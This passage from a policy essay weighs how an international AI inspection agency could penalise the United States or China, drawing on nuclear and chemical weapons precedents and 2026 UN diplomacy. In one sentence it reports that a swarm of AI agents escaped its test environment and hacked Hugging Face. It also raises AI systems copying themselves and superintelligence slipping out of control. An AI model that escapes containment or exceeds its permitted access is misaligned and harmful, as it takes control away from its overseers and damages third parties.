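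The agency has therefore never had to enforce its rules against any of the five. The United States never promised not to build bombs, so if inspectors found material missing from an American reactor, this would not show that it had broken such a promise. The treaty obliges the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but it does not assign inspectors to check whether they do. Of the other nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left.

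The agency has used its powers most fully against governments without a veto, and even in those cases the results depended on what the Security Council's permanent members wanted. In 2006 all five were willing to put pressure on Iran. Twenty years later the Board voted by a similar process, and the gap in inspectors' knowledge was even more serious, but two of the five obstructed action.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent in one respect, because its inspection duties also apply to the United States, Russia and China. These equal rules got the United States and Russia to accept inspection, but not punishment. Both countries destroyed their declared stockpiles while inspectors watched. Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" of another at about 12 hours' notice, although none ever has. Wasil describes what happened when Syria used chemical weapons and when the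 United States accused Russia of using them in Ukraine. The other members suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia shielded it in the Security Council. Russia lost its seat on the convention's executive council, but nobody officially investigated the American accusation.

### What the nuclear record suggests for AI

Wasil's main conclusion is that an AI agency could supply trusted facts but would depend on great powers to act on them. He takes the American withdrawal from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a warning that any agreement can fail when a major government changes its mind. He thinks agreements could still be useful, because they would not have to last forever. If governments stopped racing each other and did the most dangerous research in a joint laboratory, even a few decades of compliance might give scientists time to learn how to control very capable systems. On that view, an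 agency could succeed without ever punishing the United States or China, if both saw enough benefit in waiting.

Brundage reached a similar judgement in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran in June 2025. He thought hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings, yet the war had started anyway. In his view, an inspectorate could help governments keep promises they wanted to keep, such as stopping terrorists from using AI to design biological weapons, but it could not tell them what to do about a state that refused to follow the rules. Even agreement on the facts has weakened since then, and by June 2026 Iran, Russia and China were jointly calling Grossi's reports political.

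Writers disagree about whether AI would be easier to monitor than nuclear material. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that it would be harder, because private companies develop AI, many more people have access to it, and it is already part of the ordinary economy. Brundage is more hopeful about the hardware. Advanced AI depends on chips made largely by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, with machines from one Dutch company, ASML, whereas nine countries already have nuclear weapons. Inspectors might be able to find the ten largest data centres fairly easily.

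Both can be right, because counting chips is a different task from finding out how people use them. Brundage calls the second task the "last mile". Inspectors would have more trouble with the hundredth-largest data centre than with the tenth, and even more trouble finding out whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. The agency had a similar problem in Iran before the strikes. It could measure enriched uranium but could not tell whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb.

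Speed may be an even greater problem. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for some dangerous changes to an AI system could be hours or even seconds, though he says the most dangerous activities might take months. An agency that took 15 months to get from a finding to a penalty could deter such a breach only if the violator would still care about the penalty after getting what it wanted.

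Brundage suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might one day help inspectors keep up, but he does not know for which risks this would work. Faster detection would help most if governments had already agreed on the consequences of a breach. The great powers did this for Iran with snapback, an automatic penalty, but have not accepted one for themselves. Baruch asked for such an agreement in 1946, and it would also have bound the United States, which then had the only nuclear bombs.

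## What an international AI agency could do about the United States or China

The governments now asking for an international AI agency want much less than Baruch did. On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched an appeal at the UN signed by 20 other leaders and ministers. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) urges UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when an AI system crosses a capability threshold. Such a threshold is a level of ability, for example at breaking into computer networks, that governments agree to treat as dangerous. The signatories also want companies to let independent evaluators test systems before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents.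 They name no penalty for a state that refuses to comply.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

No leader of a permanent member of the Security Council was among the first signatories. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, but France did not sign. The statement stayed open for others to join. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that neither the United States nor China signed, although most leading developers are in those two countries.

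The American government objects to any international control of AI, so leaving out penalties would not win it over. In February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote in the General Assembly on appointments to a 40-member scientific panel that writes reports. The Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, and only Paraguay voted with the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk.

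Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). A day later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). Kratsios had told the Council a year earlier that he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He preferred that governments build their own expertise and share good practice.

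China speaks more warmly of international rules and has founded its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as a push to shape the governance of technology outside the UN system, and lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), its stated aims are to promote cooperation and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", and they do not include inspections. Kazakhstan's president took his country into the Chinese organisation and also signed the Norwegian and Finnish call, so at least one government sees the two as compatible.

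The Security Council held its first meeting on the dangers of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control, on 23 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Council for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems for states to evaluate the most advanced models and verify commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response, and accused "certain major Powers" of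 seeking "digital hegemony". According to Xinhua's Chinese report of the meeting, Russia's delegate said that each state should decide its own controls and that talks should proceed by consensus, which would give every government a veto.

Five days after the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for verification. On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, António Guterres asked UN members to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit sought common principles that each country could adapt, rather than a treaty or binding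 rules. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the request.

The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December to build support for a global dialogue in May 2027. Biometric Update lists enforcement among the unsettled questions, including whether an international body would have its own powers or leave enforcement to national governments.

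### A developer crosses the line

Suppose the United States and China have both joined an agency, which neither has offered to do. Members have promised to give notice before any developer on their territory passes an agreed capability threshold. Inspectors then report that a developer in one of the two countries has passed the threshold without the required notice. That country's government denies the report and refuses the inspectors access.

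The inspectors would have trouble proving what they reported. They can only be sure what a system can do by testing it, and the government has just refused to let them. They might have a whistleblower's account, a jump in a data centre's electricity use or an unexplained delivery of chips. But nobody can dispute that the government refused access. If the agreement made refusal a breach in itself, members could act on it without first settling how capable the system is.

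The government may not have known what the developer was doing. Chayes and Chayes would treat that as a lack of capacity, and would expect a government that wanted to comply to let the inspectors in and correct the breach. If the government refuses, it is shielding the breach, and the members have to decide what to do about a powerful state. Four designs would give them different ways to respond.

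| Design | Who decides on a penalty | What the violator can lose | Its easiest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to the Security Council | The Council, subject to veto | Only its good name, if it uses the veto | Veto the draft |
| Suspension by majority vote | The agency's members | Its vote and the agency's services | Leave, or work through a rival body |
| Certification | The agency, then each importing government | Foreign sales, and perhaps supplies of chips | Tariffs, or withholding its own AI services |
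| A treaty centred on the two powers | In practice, the other power | The other power's restraint, then trade | The same measures in return |

### Referral to the Security Council

An agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would report the breach to the Security Council. The Council would first have to decide that an unannounced AI system threatened the peace. France made part of the case for this in September, when it argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain. But the United States or China could veto any such decision about itself.

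If anyone even put a draft resolution to a vote, the violator would veto it, then face some bad publicity and a debate in the General Assembly. It could also punish the agency for reporting it by withholding dues or closing other data centres to inspectors.

If the Council did nothing, the agency would still have done everything its rules required, so members would have no reason to expect less of its inspectors next time. But its legitimacy would suffer. Referral might work well against a third country, since the United States and China could both want to stop a new competitor. Under this design, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which signed the September call, would be accepting penalties that the two strongest AI powers could never face. They might accept that exemption for nuclear weapons, where it is nearly sixty years old, and still object to a new one for AI.

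### Suspension by majority vote

Members could avoid the veto by writing their own voting rule, as Baruch wanted. If an agency with 193 members could suspend one of them by a two-thirds vote, and every member voted, 65 governments could block the suspension. China's organisation has 29 founding members, so China would need at least 36 more votes even if all of them supported it, and Kazakhstan, for one, might not. The United States can be even more isolated, as the February vote on the scientific panel showed. But the governments that opposed the Americans in that vote risked very little, and the several American allies among them would be more reluctant to suspend a country that helps defend them.

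A suspended country would lose its vote and whatever the agency provides. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to the Security Council that governments and technical experts should have secure channels for sharing newly discovered weaknesses and threats. If the agency ran such channels, members would have some reason to stay in good standing. But the countries with the leading developers would supply most of the warnings, so excluding one of them could leave the other members less safe than the country they excluded.

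The agency could limit this damage by suspending a member's rights while leaving its duties in place. A suspended government would still have to accept inspections and report incidents. It might refuse, as Russia did when it stopped paying the Council of Europe, but refusing would be a second breach.

Leaving the agency would also be easier for either country than leaving the UN would have been for Russia, which had a veto worth keeping. China could do its diplomacy on AI through Shanghai. The United States has said that it will support "like-minded" countries that want to develop AI in line with shared values, and it could organise them without the agency.

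Failing to impose a penalty would hurt this agency more than it would hurt one that has to refer cases to the Security Council. Its members couldn't blame a veto, so everyone would see that they had chosen not to act, just as the General Assembly chose not to penalize the Soviet Union in 1964.

### Certification and market access

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, describes a design that relies on access to markets. An international organisation would certify countries, not companies, after checking that their regulators hold developers to common standards. Members would ban by law the import of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The design is partly modelled on the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping and combat money laundering.

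In the test case, the agency would withdraw the certificate of the United States or China, and each importing government would apply its own ban. Every AI company in that country would lose sales because one developer had crossed the threshold and the government was protecting it. The other companies would have good reason to press their government to open the site, as American steel users pressed Bush to lift his tariffs.

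The idea already has one supporter among the permanent members, French President Emmanuel Macron. He told the Bridgetown summit by video that companies or countries wanting access to markets should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a separate statement signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports the proposal but does not specify who would judge whether a signatory had followed the principles.

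A certificate also avoids a weakness of WTO retaliation, which is limited to the trade that the injured member has lost. An importing government would not have to show that the unannounced system had caused it any loss, but it might have to defend the import ban at the WTO as a genuine safety or security measure.

The violator's loss would depend on how many governments kept to the ban. If it gains 10 units from the breach and would lose 40 if all its foreign sales stopped, the countries that keep the ban must account for more than a quarter of those sales for the loss to exceed the gain. The United States could try to break up such a group by offering separate deals, as it did in the gambling dispute. It could also cut off the AI services that the importing countries' hospitals, banks and armies rely on. China could respond by restricting its own exports.

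It would also be difficult to say which goods the ban covered. Engineers may have used an AI product to design a car, for example, even though the car is not one itself. A ban that covered such goods would stop most trade with the world's two largest economies, while a narrower one would encourage companies to hide how they use AI. Neither would do much about open models, which anyone can download without shipping anything that customs officers could stop. China has encouraged open-source AI, so a trade penalty might hurt its developers less than American companies that charge for access.

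Inaction would do more direct harm here, because the certificate is what the agency offers its members, and importers would rely on it instead of doing their own checks. If the agency left a violator's certificate in force to avoid a quarrel, it would tell importers that a system was under proper control even though inspectors had not been able to see it. Governments that noticed would go back to judging each country for themselves.

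### A treaty centred on the two powers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI could cause human extinction, would have the United States and China police each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that aims to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task, possibly for decades. Its Executive Council would start with only the two countries. They could add other members with special influence over AI, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that the rules are easy to change.

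Their limits concern the amount of computation used to train a system, which is easier to measure than its abilities.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, four times the upper limit. To enforce that limit, the United States and China would find and monitor existing AI chips, track new ones and ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need to be where the chips are. Each country would also gather its own intelligence, so neither would have to rely on an agency or the other country to know whether the rules were being followed.

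Counting chips would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year as methods improve. After four years, a developer could do what now takes 10²⁴ operations with about 1.2 × 10²², which is close to the level that needs no monitoring. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better methods too. Inspectors would have to interview scientists and protect whistleblowers, and could still miss an idea that a few people had kept to themselves.

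If China refused access in the test case, the United States could act on its own evidence without persuading a hundred other governments, and it would no longer feel bound to hold back its own developers. Scher and colleagues also list diplomacy, sanctions and, if those fail, other ways to disrupt the work, but they intend these tools mainly for outsiders and "rogue" projects. Neither member of a two-member council can outvote the other, and a physical attack on a data centre in either country could start the kind of war that Inis Claude thought no voting rule could prevent. The proposed treaty therefore includes a dispute process meant to limit "Protective Actions" to those that are necessary.

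If the other power did nothing, the agreement would soon lose its purpose. Smaller members would have given up advanced chips or put them under inspection to uphold a limit that one of its two sponsors was ignoring. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might end up weighing the danger of a rival's hidden project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building the same thing themselves.

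This design also places the heaviest demands on states with no say in running it. Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to countries that stay out, and would impose sanctions on reluctant ones if necessary. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else would catch up within a couple of years if both countries did. But Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying at the launch of China's organisation that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". A council of two is hard to reconcile with that view, or with Franck's condition that people see the process behind a rule as fair.

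Scher and colleagues accept that neither power was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building steps, then adding limits as political support grows. The United States and China reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents in September 2026, which could be a first step of this kind, but neither government has promised further steps.

### Who controls the chips

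Neither the United States nor China depends on an outside power as Britain depended on the United States during the Suez Crisis. Either could put pressure on the other, but it would also gain from a verdict against its rival, so other governments would have reason to doubt any evidence it offered.

Chips are the nearest equivalent to the dollars Britain needed during the Suez crisis of 1956. A country cut off from new chips would find it harder to build larger systems, even if it cared little about its reputation. Nuclear inspectors have never had a comparable supply to control, since many countries can mine uranium. The Dutch prime minister signed the September call, and his country is home to ASML, whose machines the leading chipmakers need.

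But this pressure would work much better against China than against the United States. TSMC is in Taiwan, which depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack and would be extremely unlikely to cut off American companies if an agency asked it to. Taiwan is also not a UN member, and China would probably oppose its joining an agency as a state. A rule that looked the same for both powers would therefore be much harsher on China, which could fairly call it selective enforcement.

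A cut-off would also come too late to stop the system that inspectors had reported, because its developer would already have the chips and could keep using them. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, which might force a violator to spend a decade rebuilding before it could do serious harm. They chose monitoring instead, to preserve AI's existing benefits, and accepted that a violator could move much faster.

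### Faster than a vote

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 can manage at low precision. Together they would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 28 hours. Sixteen of these chips would need about two years. Inspectors therefore have plenty of time to find a small hidden site, but almost none to stop a large known one once a government has decided to break the rules. By comparison, the first UN penalty against Iran took 15 months.

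National governments can act much faster. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models after a report that people could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at Bridgetown that governments should be able to cut off access to models in an emergency, UA.News reported. But in the test case, the government that could cut off access is the one that has refused to cooperate.

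Delay matters more if the developer's new system would help its country withstand a penalty. In the earlier example, a state gained 10 units from a breach and lost 30 if punished, so it obeyed if it thought punishment was at least one third likely. If the state sees a 50% chance that the new system will make it rich or strong enough to ignore the penalty by the time the penalty arrives, the expected loss from punishment falls to 15. The state will then obey only if it thinks punishment is at least two thirds likely. If it sees more than a two-thirds chance of escaping the penalty's effects, even certain punishment would not deter it.

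Some people also fear harm that no later penalty could undo. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single uncontrolled superintelligence to that of a nuclear war. Others consider this far-fetched, and Kratsios told the Security Council that advances in AI would benefit Americans. A government can see the problem for enforcement without settling this dispute. Sanctions can make a country give up a base or pay compensation, but they cannot recall an AI system that has copied itself or a virus design that has been published. Members would benefit more from a power to pause a suspicious training run while inspectors check it than from a heavier fine afterwards.

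The fear of irreversible harm also makes false alarms more dangerous. A government that thinks one breach could be fatal may want to attack before inspectors have finished. The United States and Britain did this in Iraq, and the weapons they expected were not there. An AI agency whose reports might trigger an attack would have to make accusations slowly and carefully, even though its members would be especially eager for a quick answer.

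### The case for starting with verification alone

The most practical reason to begin without penalties is that the United States and China, the agency's two essential members, might then join. The United States voted against a panel of scientists who can only write reports, so it is hard to imagine its current government accepting penalties imposed by a majority. But earlier American and Russian governments accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A future American government might accept inspections of data centres if China had to accept them too, and AI companies have asked for something similar.

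An inspectorate could also change what the United States and China do without threatening either. Suppose each would like to slow down if it could trust the other to do the same, and its leaders value the possible outcomes as follows.

| This power's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

A power should hold back if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will too. If each put that chance at 50%, both would race and get 4, although both would prefer the 10 they would get by holding back. If inspectors raised each side's estimate to 80%, both could hold back even without a threat of punishment. Brundage thought an inspectorate could help governments keep this kind of promise.

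Information can help even when cheating is tempting. If the value of racing alone for a year rises from 8 to 12, above the 10 each power gets when both hold back, trust alone will not stop either from racing. But if inspectors detect the breach after three months and the other power then joins the race, the violator gets 12 for a quarter of the year and 4 for the rest. That averages 6, less than the 10 it would have got by holding back. In this example, cheating is worthwhile only if inspectors take more than nine months to detect it.

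Another reason for patience is that nobody yet agrees on what to enforce. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, was still asking the Security Council in September for a common definition of an AI incident. Governments have also not agreed to recognise each other's test results. An agency that punished countries under such uncertain standards might punish the wrong one, and it would lose members' trust before it had learned to do its job. A few years of ordinary inspections would show which measurements were reliable.

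Supporters of an agency that only inspects and reports can add that members may agree to stronger penalties later, as governments did when they created the WTO. In the meantime, the agency would not disappoint anyone by failing to impose sanctions, because it would never have promised to impose them.

### The case against

An agency that cannot penalise anyone may not be able to verify much. In the test case the government has refused access, and if refusing carries no penalty, inspectors will see only what governments are willing to show them. Even a right to demand inspections may go unused, as it has under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the American and Chinese governments could freely turn inspectors away, the agency's findings would be most reliable for the countries that people worried about least.

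Partial inspection could leave members worse off than no inspection. Suppose the agency inspected nine of a country's ten largest data centres and found nothing wrong. Other governments might cut back their own intelligence work and slow their developers down, while the inspected country did its forbidden training in the tenth. The agency would have raised their confidence in the country's compliance from 50% to 80%, as in the table, when the true chance of compliance was much lower.

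Critics can also object to the argument from information even if they accept its premises. The violator in the second example loses because its rival starts racing too. If both powers agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous, this response creates the danger they feared. A trade penalty or a cut in chip supplies would at least punish the violator without making a disaster more likely.

Penalties may also be harder to add later than the history of trade suggests. Large exporters gained from stronger trade rulings because they expected to win some cases, whereas a country far ahead in AI would expect only to lose. While it is unclear who will lead, both powers have some reason to accept a rule that might protect them from the other. Once one is ahead, it would have little reason to agree, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how long an exemption for the leaders can last. Scher and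 colleagues argue that delay also makes inspection harder, because the number of unmonitored chips grows each year that governments wait.

Even if the agency has no penalties, members who receive a report of a breach may each decide to respond themselves by imposing tariffs, cutting off chips or, as Israel and the United States did with Iran, sending bombers. A government that expected its rivals to punish it anyway might prefer a body that limited how they could do so.

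The strongest argument against heavy penalties is that they would keep the most important countries out of the treaty, leaving the other members with no agreed right to inspect anything there. That argument is weaker against a small, automatic penalty for delaying inspectors, which governments could adopt without giving the agency any power to punish what inspectors find. If a government kept inspectors out for more than, say, 48 hours, the agency would announce it, and the member would lose its vote and its access to other members' inspection reports until it let the inspectors in. Nobody would need to vote, so nobody could block the penalty or be blamed for imposing it. The United States and China might still refuse to sign, but they would find that harder to explain than refusing to accept sanctions, because they would be objecting only to a penalty for breaking a promise to let inspectors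 in.
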